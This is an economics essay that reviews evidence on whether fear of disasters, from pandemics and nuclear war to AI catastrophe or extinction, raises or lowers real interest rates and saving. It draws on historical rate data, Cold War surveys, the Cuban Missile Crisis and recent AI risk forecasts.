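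Nakamura and colleagues conclude that short-term bonds provided substantial insurance in only about 70% of disasters. This figure depends on returns that are hard to measure, because official prices do not show what an owner could have sold an asset for when governments control prices or markets close. The Nazi government imposed controls on asset prices in 1943 that lasted until 1948. Other markets closed, including the French stock exchange in 1940 and 1941.

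### After pandemics and wars

Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics*, study how European real interest rates since the fourteenth century changed after nineteen pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people, from the Black Death to the swine flu of 2009. Because yearly rates jump around, they first estimate the slower-moving "natural" rate, the level that balances saving and investment when prices are stable. They then compare how this rate changed after a pandemic ended with the change expected from the rate's recent history.

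Twenty years after a pandemic, the natural rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would have been without one. The next table gives estimates from a version of the analysis that also accounts for wars, using data since 1495. A year counts as a war year if more than 20,000 soldiers died in European wars.

| Years afterward | Effect of a pandemic (points) | Effect of a war (points) |
|---|---|---|
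| 10 | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| 20 | −1.30 | +0.60 |
| 30 | −1.04 | +0.58 |
| 40 | −0.77 | +0.19 |

The twenty-year effects are statistically significant, but the estimates at ten and forty years could be due to chance.

Jordà and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each event destroys. A pandemic kills workers but leaves farms and buildings intact, so capital becomes plentiful relative to labour and earns less. Wars also destroy capital, which makes the remaining capital more valuable. British wages support this explanation. They were about 7% higher than expected twenty years after a pandemic and showed no clear change twenty years after a war. In England, the Black Death cut the labour supply by 25–40%, and the return on land fell from about 8% to 5%.

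Survivors may also have saved more because they feared another pandemic, as Jordà and colleagues acknowledge. But fear should be strongest soon after the deaths, and the estimated effect on interest rates is still almost zero ten years later. This delay fits the gradual effect of a worker shortage better than a panic, though it is not decisive because the method smooths out sudden changes.

The results also show how rates move after disasters, not how they move when people expect one. Jordà and colleagues measure changes from the year before a pandemic ended, and several pandemics lasted for decades. The starting point is therefore often a year in which people were already dying and frightened, so the starting rate would already reflect any fall caused by fear. A saver who foresaw the pandemic might have wanted a higher rate, because of the chance of dying or because survivors would earn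 higher wages.

There were few pandemics, and some were local. The plagues of London and Marseille each killed about 100,000 people, too few to make labour scarce across Europe. The estimated fall in rates is slightly larger without the six smallest pandemics and hardly changes without the Black Death and the Spanish flu.

Mehra and Prescott objected that, if the rare-disaster theory were right, real rates should have climbed as World War II receded. Over five centuries, rates did rise on average after wars. This pattern fits Barro's theory, but lost capital, government debt and fear of default could each produce the same rise without any change in p, the probability of disaster.

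### The fall in rates since the 1980s

Real interest rates fell for decades before 2021, in a period when rich countries had few disasters. The yield on one-year American Treasury debt, after subtracting forecast inflation, averaged 2.9% in 1984–2000 and −0.5% in 2001–2021. The ratio of share prices to dividends rose only from 42 to 51, but it should have risen much more if people had simply become more eager to save.

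In 2018 Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio explained this partly by greater fear of disaster, which makes safe debt more valuable without making shares equally attractive. They fitted a growth model with rare disasters to interest rates, share prices and growth to see which changes could account for all three. Miller and colleagues repeat the exercise in a simpler model, keeping Farhi and Gourio's assumptions of γ = 12, an EIS of 2 and a 15% loss of consumption. The rise in p from 2.1% to 4.8% comes from this simpler model.

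Their own explanation keeps p constant and changes the expected losses on government debt. It uses γ = 5, an EIS of 2 and a 30% loss of consumption. These parameters imply the following breakdown of the 3.4-point fall in the yield.

| Cause | Farhi and Gourio's assumptions (points) | Miller and colleagues' explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Greater patience | 1.4 | 0.9 |
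| Higher disaster probability | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lower default and inflation risk | 0 | 2.0 |

In the second column, the rate on a truly safe loan falls only from 1.4% to about zero. The rest of the fall in yields comes from investors' growing trust in government debt.

Besides the British bond returns and the steady VIX, Miller and colleagues use inflation forecasts as evidence. Professional forecasters predicted more inflation than occurred in the first period but were right on average in the second. This would happen if the earlier forecasts allowed for a small chance of an inflationary disaster that never came. They estimate that this allowance explains about half of the error. Bond and share prices also tended to move together in the first period and in opposite directions in the second, which makes sense if investors stopped expecting bonds to lose value in a disaster.

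They also consider whether investors came to value Treasury debt more because it is easy to sell. The gap between yields on highly rated company bonds and Treasuries grew by only 0.37 percentage points, so such a change can explain little of the fall.

Miller and colleagues' case against Farhi and Gourio is strong but not conclusive. The VIX covers only the next thirty days of share trading, so a steady VIX is poor evidence about a disaster that investors expect much later. Their own explanation also has a problem after 2021. In a more detailed version of their model, the expected loss on bonds in a disaster has to rise to 18.6% to match yields in 2022–2024, compared with 13.2% in 1984–2000. If investors feared inflation that much, ordinary Treasury yields should have risen well above TIPS yields plus expected inflation, but the two stayed close. Miller and colleagues reply that investors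 may also fear default on TIPS, and cite research that finds more default risk priced into TIPS than into ordinary Treasuries.

Economists can observe decades of interest rates, share prices and inflation forecasts, yet they still disagree about whether a change of 1.5 points or more came from p or from R. This disagreement suggests that fear of disaster is hard to infer from yields.

### Disasters missing from the record

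The record is also least complete for disasters after which markets did not reopen. The Bolshevik government cancelled Russia's debts in 1918, so holders of tsarist bonds had an R of zero, and fear of that outcome would have raised yields. Barro and Ursúa left Russia out because they had not yet assembled reliable data. Their sample is therefore more informative about disasters in which bonds kept some value.

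Historical data cannot include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Its absence is weak evidence about the risk from a new technology, and no evidence of how savers would respond to that risk. Past disasters can therefore be used to test only the claim that survivable disasters lower the safe rate. Fear of extinction, for example from nuclear war, may still have affected interest rates, but yields alone cannot show how many people expected a war with no survivors.

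## Evidence from people who expected to die early

The extinction effect on interest rates depends on people saving less when they doubt they will live to spend their savings. The closest evidence comes from the Cold War, when many people thought a nuclear war might kill them and everyone they knew, and from people who learned that their lives would probably be shorter or longer than they had expected.

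### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, argued that a greater threat of war shortens the period people plan for, which makes them less willing to postpone consumption. To test this, he added a measure of the threat to a standard equation for the saving rate. He used opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. He found that Americans saved less when the threat was greater.

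The Doomsday Clock is a crude measure. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, give its settings as two minutes to midnight in 1953, seven in 1960 and twelve in 1963, so it did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. A measure that changes so seldom provides few independent observations, and pensions, taxes and the age of the population, which can also affect saving, changed over the same decades. Russett (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings*, used a newly compiled series of polls alongside the clock and found that fear of war had a significant negative effect on saving in much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

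Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod (1990) used surveys from nineteen rich countries in 1981–84. After controlling for other influences on saving, he found that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten points higher.

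That difference in saving is too large to be the effect of fear alone. If the extra 10% of people who expected a war had average incomes and nobody else behaved differently, their saving would have to fall by 41% of their income. The estimate would be more plausible if the share who expected war partly reflected how worried everyone else was, which it may. With only nineteen countries, some national difference that Slemrod did not measure could also explain much of the result.

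Slemrod's estimate also does badly at predicting American saving in the 1980s. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989, though the questions were not identical. If the estimate applied to this change, the American saving rate should have risen by about nine percentage points. Instead, Americans saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983.

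Those Gallup figures come from Russett and Slemrod (1992). Their paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1993 and compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990 with 431 respondents. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, earlier evidence supported the hypothesis but was not conclusive, and nobody had designed a survey specifically to test it.

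People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, as opposed to running down their savings. They also tended to have increased their saving less, or cut it more, and to plan to save less relative to what they were already saving. All three relationships were statistically significant, even after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

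The psychological controls matter because an anxious or impulsive person might both fear war and save little, without one causing the other. No list of controls can fully rule this out. The timing was also unfortunate because the Cold War was ending by 1990. Between the two surveys, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States entered a recession, which gave people new reasons to worry about both war and money.

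All these studies therefore find that greater fear of war is associated with less saving. The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues mistakenly says the opposite about the American results, though it describes the international comparison correctly. The Doomsday Clock may have contributed to the confusion, because more minutes to midnight mean less danger. A positive correlation between minutes and saving is therefore a negative correlation between fear and saving.

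### What people thought a nuclear war would do

Fear of nuclear war is good evidence about extinction only if people thought nobody would survive, and most Americans in the early 1960s did not think so. *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer 2021) cites a 1963 Gallup poll in which most people put their own chance of surviving a nuclear war at 50% or less. But in another survey that year, a majority believed the United States could recover from one.

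They expected a disaster with a death share m of perhaps a half. Suppose that survivors would also lose half of their consumption and that γ is 2. An extra unit of consumption would then be worth four times as much to a survivor as it would without the war, but a person without heirs would have only a 50% chance of surviving to use it. On average, a dollar of savings that kept its real value would therefore be worth twice as much to that person in the war as without it, so fear of war should make people save more.

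The surveys show the opposite. One explanation is that people also expected to lose their savings, a reasonable fear because homes, banks and company records were concentrated in cities that people expected the Soviet Union to attack. If the war destroyed half of savings' real value, the two effects in this example would cancel, and if it destroyed more, people would want to save less. A lower γ would also weaken the reason to save more. At γ = 1, the war gives no reason to save more even if savings keep all their value.

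The nuclear studies therefore support the general idea that people save less when they doubt they will benefit from their savings. The studies cannot show whether people doubted their own survival or the survival of their property.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would block further weapons deliveries. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The crisis is a useful test of how financial markets react to the risk of nuclear war because the danger rose and fell within a few weeks.

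American shares fell by 2.63% on the day after the speech, according to Finer. They had fallen by 6.95% on one day that May, when there was no such crisis. The yield on a four-week Treasury bill moved even less, falling by 0.0052 percentage points.

The beliefs that Finer infers from opinion polls and from the history of seven crises between 1953 and 1965 illustrate how small this is. He estimates that a typical crisis lasted 0.3 years and had a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war, which makes the yearly hazard during a crisis about 30%. The table shows the annual yield on a very short bill that the formulas from earlier sections imply if investors suddenly came to hold that belief. It assumes that γ = 2, that survivors lose half of their consumption, and that investors have no heirs.

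| What investors expect from a nuclear war | Change in the short yield (points) |
|---|---|
| Nobody survives | +30 |
| Half of people survive, bills pay in full | −30 |
| Half of people survive, bills lose half their value | 0 |
| Everyone survives, bills pay in full | −90 |

The yield changed by almost exactly zero, probably because investors thought war much less likely than 9%, or because something else held the yield steady. Large effects could instead have cancelled out, as in the third row, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for effects of this size to balance so precisely. They balance in much this way in Finer's model because he chooses how much bills would repay after a war, and how much investors care about payments to their heirs, so that the model reproduces the actual change in the yield.

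In October and early November, the Federal Reserve put particular emphasis on keeping the money market as steady as possible, according to the New York Fed. A central bank that supplies cash whenever short rates begin to rise can hide much of the effect of fear on those rates, so the bill yield is weak evidence either way.

Longer bonds provide better evidence. A 9% chance that humanity would not survive the crisis should have raised the ten-year yield by 0.94 percentage points. According to Convex Trade's *10Y Treasury Yield in 1962*, the yield stayed between 3.78% and 4.13% all year and reached both extremes before May. Even a rise across that whole range would correspond to only a 3.4% chance of extinction. So bondholders either did not expect extinction or did not act on that expectation.

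Burdekin and Siklos also examined the gaps between Treasury yields of different maturities. The gaps were fairly stable during the crisis, apart from some sharp one-day increases, especially between ten-year and six-month yields. Most narrowed once the danger had passed. Fear of imminent extinction should have narrowed the gap between ten-year and six-month yields, because a 1% chance of extinction within a few weeks adds about two percentage points to the annual yield on a six-month bill but only 0.1 points to the ten-year yield. A wider gap fits better with investors wanting short-term safe assets, as they would before a disaster they expected to survive, but a few days of increases are weak evidence.

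Share prices give clearer evidence that investors expected something to be left after a nuclear war. Finer compared companies headquartered in the ten most populous urban areas, which military planners and the public thought were likely targets, with companies elsewhere. After controlling for industry and usual sensitivity to the market, he found that the big-city companies' shares fell 0.73 percentage points more on the day after Kennedy's speech. Among the larger half of companies, the difference was 0.99 points, and it shrank as the crisis ended.

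Extinction would have made all these companies equally worthless, so fear of it cannot explain the difference. Investors must have thought that a company outside the major cities might still be worth something after a war, and that its shareholders might still own it. Gold and commodities would also have been worthless after extinction, yet Time reported that week that gold in London rose to its highest price of the year and that speculators who expected shortages bid up sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton.

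The market's small reaction is harder to interpret. Finer's model matches it with a risk aversion (γ) of 2.00 if a war would halve survivors' consumption and 1.41 if it would destroy 90% of it, whereas models of rare disasters usually assume 3 to 6. He suggests that investors may have underreacted or been less averse to risk than economists assume, or that opinion polls may not reflect the beliefs of the people who set prices. Prices may also have adjusted before the crisis. In his model, short yields fall by about 0.1 points when a calm period gives way to a tense one, far more than when the crisis itself begins.

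Burdekin and Siklos think investors saw little chance of war, but they also point out that nobody could hedge against it. A bet on a market collapse would have paid off only in a war that the trader would probably not survive. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about betting on extinction from AI, and in 1962 it applied to a danger that was widely reported.

Behaviour outside the markets may have changed more. Burdekin and Siklos cite a 2017 study by Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang, who found that births rose nine months after the crisis in states near Cuba and in states with more military installations. In Florida the increase was nearly 0.2 children per thousand women. Raschky and Wang suggest that people who feared for their lives cared less about the future and spent more time on leisure and sex. That would fit the theory, but births may instead have risen because frightened couples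 stayed at home.

### People who learned how long they might live

Evidence about individual deaths doesn't depend on what a war would leave behind. Chow and colleagues review several studies in which life expectancy, or beliefs about it, changed or differed between people.

Two of these studies come from Malawi, where AIDS had greatly shortened lives. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler (2018) compared places that received an effective treatment earlier with places that received it later. People saved more and spent more on education where the treatment had arrived. In an experiment, Alberto Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave more accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

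The experiment is the better test of the theory because it changed only what people believed. The AIDS treatment also kept people healthy enough to work, so some of the extra saving may have come from higher incomes. However, livestock and crops need years of care from their owner, so they depend more on the owner's survival than a bond would.

The largest effect in the review comes from a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to about 60. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) compared people who carried the gene but learned of it at different ages. Those who found out early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

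An early death alone can hardly explain such a large difference. Suppose that a degree raises a person's earnings by the same amount every year from age 22 to 65, and that they discount the future at 5% a year. Dying at 60 would then reduce the degree's value by only about 4%. But symptoms often begin in a carrier's thirties or forties, and having to stop work at 45 would reduce the degree's value by about 23%. The carriers were probably responding as much to the prospect of a long illness as to an early death. Illness can affect financial saving differently, because a sick person may need money for care.

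American survey data give more direct evidence about the saving decision in the formula. Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their chances of survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after controlling for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social and economic circumstances. The study compares different people at one time, so, like the telephone surveys about nuclear war, it can't rule out that pessimists differ from optimists in ways the surveys didn't measure.

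These results all have the sign the theory predicts, and the changes in life expectancy are roughly comparable to those people fear from AI. For someone who would otherwise live exactly forty more years, an extinction hazard of 1% a year reduces expected remaining life to about 33 years. A hazard of 0.1% a year reduces it by less than ten months, which would affect few people's plans.

Evidence from people's own risk of death may also understate how strongly they would respond to extinction risk, since farmers in Malawi who die can leave their cattle to their children. This doesn't apply to education, which can't be inherited.

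A survey of people who fear AI would be a closer match, but it would have to ask exactly what they fear. Someone who expects AI to take their job in five years has a strong reason to save more now, while someone who expects it to kill everyone has a reason to save less. A general question about AI worries would mix the two groups, so average saving could appear unchanged even if each group had changed its saving a great deal.

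### From individual saving to the interest rate

Chow and colleagues concede that when individuals save less, the interest rate for the whole economy may not rise. Most of these studies compare people who face much the same interest rate. They show that frightened people save less than others at that rate, but not how much the rate would change if everyone became frightened. The two studies of American history cover a whole economy over years with very different interest rates, but they measure how fear affected saving, not how it affected the rate.

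How much fear of an early death raises the interest rate depends on how saving and investment respond to the rate. Suppose that fear reduces the amount people want to save at any given rate by 1% of national income, and that each extra percentage point of interest raises it by 0.5% of national income. In a closed economy, saving has to equal investment, so the rate rises until they match again.

| Fall in investment per point of interest (% of income) | Rise in the rate (points) | Fall in actual saving (% of income) |
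|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Historical data on national saving are therefore hard to use to test a theory about interest rates, because the more clearly fear reduces total saving, the less it affects the rate.

The nuclear studies may be compatible with Mehra and Prescott's complaint that real rates did not follow the danger of war. If Americans saved less when they were afraid, investment may also have fallen, or foreigners may have lent the difference. Foreign lending matters even more for the comparison of nineteen countries. A country whose people are afraid can save much less than its neighbours without paying a noticeably higher interest rate, if it can borrow abroad at the world rate. If people in all nineteen countries became equally afraid, the countries could not all borrow from each other, and the rate would have to rise.

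Surveys also count each respondent equally, whereas bond yields depend more on people with more money. During tense periods, almost half of Americans in the polls Finer collected expected a world war within five years, but only about a third of college graduates and people with high incomes did. These groups were more likely to own shares, and probably bonds too. Fear could therefore be widespread in a telephone survey but have a much smaller effect on yields.

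Real interest rates were unusually high in the early 1980s, when about half of Americans thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within a decade. Fear of war may have contributed, but the Federal Reserve was also raising rates to bring down inflation, and the American government was borrowing heavily. Either could have produced high real rates without any fear of war.

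## Evidence from forecasts: what kind of catastrophe AI might cause

Some forecasts about AI distinguish a catastrophe that kills many people from one that kills everyone, whereas surveys about nuclear war usually asked how likely a war was and seldom what would remain afterward. The AI forecasts therefore give some idea of which effect on interest rates should be larger if investors share the forecasters' beliefs.

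### What would be left for a bondholder

A bondholder needs to know whether anyone will survive an AI catastrophe, how much the survivors will consume, and whether the borrower will still pay. The table sorts the main fears about AI by these three criteria.

| Catastrophe | Anyone alive? | Consumption of the living | Does the bond pay? | Effect of the fear on the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
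| Extinction | No | None | Nobody to collect | Rises |
| AI takes control and cancels old claims | Yes | Any level | No | Rises, as for extinction |
| AI takes control and honours old claims | Yes | Perhaps lower | Yes | Falls if people are poorer |
| Attack, pandemic or war aided by AI | Many or most | Lower | In full or in part | Usually falls, but rises if deaths and default are large |
| Boom that impoverishes most savers | Yes | Lower for most, much higher for AI's owners | Yes | Falls if the poorer savers set the price |

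Existing lists of AI risks do not use these categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Weapons, cyberattacks and conflict mostly belong in the fourth row, but loss of control could belong in any of the first three. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Because loss of control could fit any of those three rows, a bond trader who believed him still wouldn't know whether to buy or sell.

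### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. They worked in teams, and the institute paid prizes for good arguments as well as good forecasts. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000.

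Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. The extinction shares are calculated from them.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophes | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
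| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophes | 1% | 4% | 18% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' median forecasts imply that a similar share of such catastrophes would cause extinction. On these numbers, at least three-quarters of AI catastrophes would leave survivors, although a ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believes.

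AI's extinction share is still high compared with that of other dangers. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.074%, which makes the extinction share about 2%. AI's share is almost ten times as high. If fear of nuclear war and fear of AI were equally common, fear of AI would be more likely to raise interest rates.

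The definition of catastrophe also leaves out many events that would matter to savers. World War II, which accounts for most of the disaster term in Barro's data, killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so a war of that size would not count. Neither would an AI takeover or an economic upheaval in which nobody died. Counting smaller disasters would reduce the share of catastrophes that end in extinction.

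It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. For the later dates, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast, because it could not wait until 2100 to check the answers. The experts who best predicted others' forecasts gave much lower risks, 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but there were only five of them. Short-range accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe, because experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

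Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* raised two further problems. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages. A staff member thought the wording influenced the tournament's participants less, but even a much smaller effect could greatly change the extinction share.

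### Newer forecasts

The institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their answers from May and June 2026, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. The median expert's forecast depends on how fast AI improves:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
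| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant in 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures combine extinction with other catastrophes, so they can't be used to update the shares from 2022. They suggest that investors who expect faster AI progress should also fear catastrophe more. Such investors would probably also expect faster economic growth, which raises yields and could hide the effect of survivable-disaster risk.

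Forecasters think smaller disasters are far more likely. The median expert saw a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, divides the dangers into 24 kinds and reports that the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. It defines a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

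An event that only just meets the financial threshold would hardly affect bonds. If American consumers bore the entire $100 billion loss, they would cut their spending by about half a percent. At γ = 4, a 10% chance of this within five years lowers the safe rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Most of the frequent disasters in these surveys are therefore too small to affect interest rates, and nobody can estimate the large ones well because they are so rare.

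### Questions that merge extinction with disempowerment

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the survey did not separate the two outcomes. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question.

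Suppose investors accept the 5% and are pricing a bond that matures after the danger has passed. If the whole 5% is extinction risk, the bond's price falls by 5%. If half of it is instead the risk of a catastrophe that leaves people alive with 30% less to consume and their bonds intact, the price hardly changes at γ = 2 and rises by 5.4% at γ = 4. If the AI cancels all bonds in that catastrophe, the price again falls by 5%. The survey results are compatible with all three scenarios.

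People often quote estimates of extinction risk from AI without mentioning that the question also included disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does this when it gives 14.4% as researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk" within 100 years. It also warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. This category was narrower, but it still merged extinction with a permanent collapse to fewer than a million people or to a world output of less than $1 trillion a year. For most present bondholders, a collapse to fewer than a million people is close to extinction,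 because almost all of them would be dead.

No newer survey of researchers resolves the ambiguity. Grace's team repeated theirs in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which explains the method, still listed the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but they might want that whichever catastrophe they feared.

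### Two forecasts in the formula

Some researchers explicitly refer to extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support Hubinger's number. That is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement, but an investor who believed it would still act on it.

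The next table compares Hubinger's forecast with the tournament experts' forecast for 2050. It treats Hubinger's forecast as exactly 10% and applies it to a ten-year bond. The experts' medians imply a 1.1% chance of extinction and a 3.9% chance of a catastrophe with survivors, which the table applies to a 28-year bond bought in 2022. Neither forecast covers what survivors would consume or whether governments would pay their debts, so the calculation assumes that survivors lose 30% of their consumption and that bonds pay in full. It also assumes that investors have no heirs.

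| Forecast | Change in yield, γ = 2 (points) | Change in yield, γ = 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, if a survivable catastrophe kills 10% | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| Experts, if a survivable catastrophe kills 50% | +0.04 | −0.11 |
| Hubinger, extinction only | +1.05 | +1.05 |

The experts' forecast lowers the yield at γ = 4 in both cases. At γ = 2, whether it raises or lowers the yield depends on how many people die, and the tournament's definition of a catastrophe covers the deaths of anywhere from 10% of humanity to almost everyone.

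Hubinger's forecast raises the yield by the same amount at γ = 2 and γ = 4, but only because it includes no survivable catastrophe. Someone who agreed with him and also saw a 12% chance of a catastrophe that killed 10% of people would expect no change in the yield at γ = 2. At γ = 4, a 3.6% chance would be enough to cancel the rise. An investor could therefore be as worried about extinction as Hubinger and still accept an ordinary yield.

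### A boom that makes savers poorer

Chen models the case in the last row of the first table, in which AI makes the economy richer and most savers poorer. A typical household owns publicly traded shares and lives partly on its wages. A separate group, the AI owners, holds private stakes in AI companies that the household cannot buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. The singularity ends in extinction with probability ξ. Otherwise total consumption rises by half, but the household's share halves, so the household consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as before.

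Shares in AI companies provide some protection against this. They pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%. The household gets the extra money when it is poorer, so it will pay a high price for AI shares beforehand. Chen sets γ at 4, ordinary growth at 2% a year and the weight on next year's wellbeing at 0.96. The table shows some of the resulting share prices, as multiples of yearly dividends.

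| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it ends in extinction (ξ) | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. Raising the extinction risk, ξ, to 20% reduces this to 1.7 times as much, because the protection AI shares offer against a singularity is useful only to survivors.

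Chen prices only stocks, but the model also implies a price for a safe bond. The possibility of a singularity lowers the safe rate if ξ, the fraction of singularities that end in extinction, is below a break-even value, and raises it if ξ is above. With a 25% loss for survivors, the break-even value is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, at γ = 4 and 44% at γ = 2.

| ξ | Change in safe rate from a 1% yearly chance, γ = 2 (points) | Same, γ = 4 (points) |
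|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.77 | −2.14 |
| 20% | −0.42 | −1.52 |
| 50% | +0.11 | −0.58 |
| 100% | +1.01 | +1.01 |

The tournament's extinction shares of 18% and 25% would put Chen's household well inside the range where the real interest rate falls. But these shares are for catastrophes that kill over 10% of people, so they are not estimates of ξ.

The model's interest rates and share prices are unrealistic. With Chen's parameters and no chance of a singularity, the safe rate would be almost 13%. This high rate also makes the shares in the table cheaper than actual American shares, which sold for about 51 times dividends on average between 2001 and 2021. Chen compares the model with the NASDAQ, a share index with many technology companies, which has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster-growing profits explain part of that difference. The model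 is more useful for showing the direction of the effect on bonds than for estimating its size.

Whether the prospect of a singularity raises or lowers the safe rate depends on who buys the bonds. If the household starts with 70% of total consumption, as in one of the paper's extensions, the AI owners consume 3.25 times as much after a singularity as before. An extra unit of consumption is then worth less than 1% as much to them. If they set bond prices, the prospect of a singularity would raise the safe rate almost as much as the prospect of extinction. Chen assumes that they do not trade in public share markets, but rich people can still buy Treasury bonds.

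Government policy could also reverse the sign of the effect on interest rates. In another extension, a larger singularity multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so the household's consumption halves. With no extinction risk, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of this singularity lowers the safe rate by 1.5 percentage points. If the government takes 30% of what the AI owners consume, wastes about a quarter of the proceeds and gives the rest to the household, the household ends up with 3.5 times its original consumption. The same chance then raises the rate by 0.1 points. Two savers with the same AI forecast could therefore want to trade bonds in opposite directions if they disagree about future taxes.

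In his preface, Chen explains how AI agents wrote the rest of the paper. He gave them an outline of a page and a half and a set of 25 tests, and they repeatedly revised the paper and checked it against the tests. He chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. Besides the treatment of consumption after extinction, he lists several faults that remain:

- The third proposition is wrong as stated. It says that a sufficiently risk-averse household would block AI development that benefits society as a whole, and it holds only without extinction risk. Chen blames his own instructions, but notes that the agents should have caught the mistake.
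- The agents overlooked relevant research, including Andrews and Farboodi's paper.
- They handled matters of judgment badly and could not turn a good referee's report into a coherent revision without detailed guidance.

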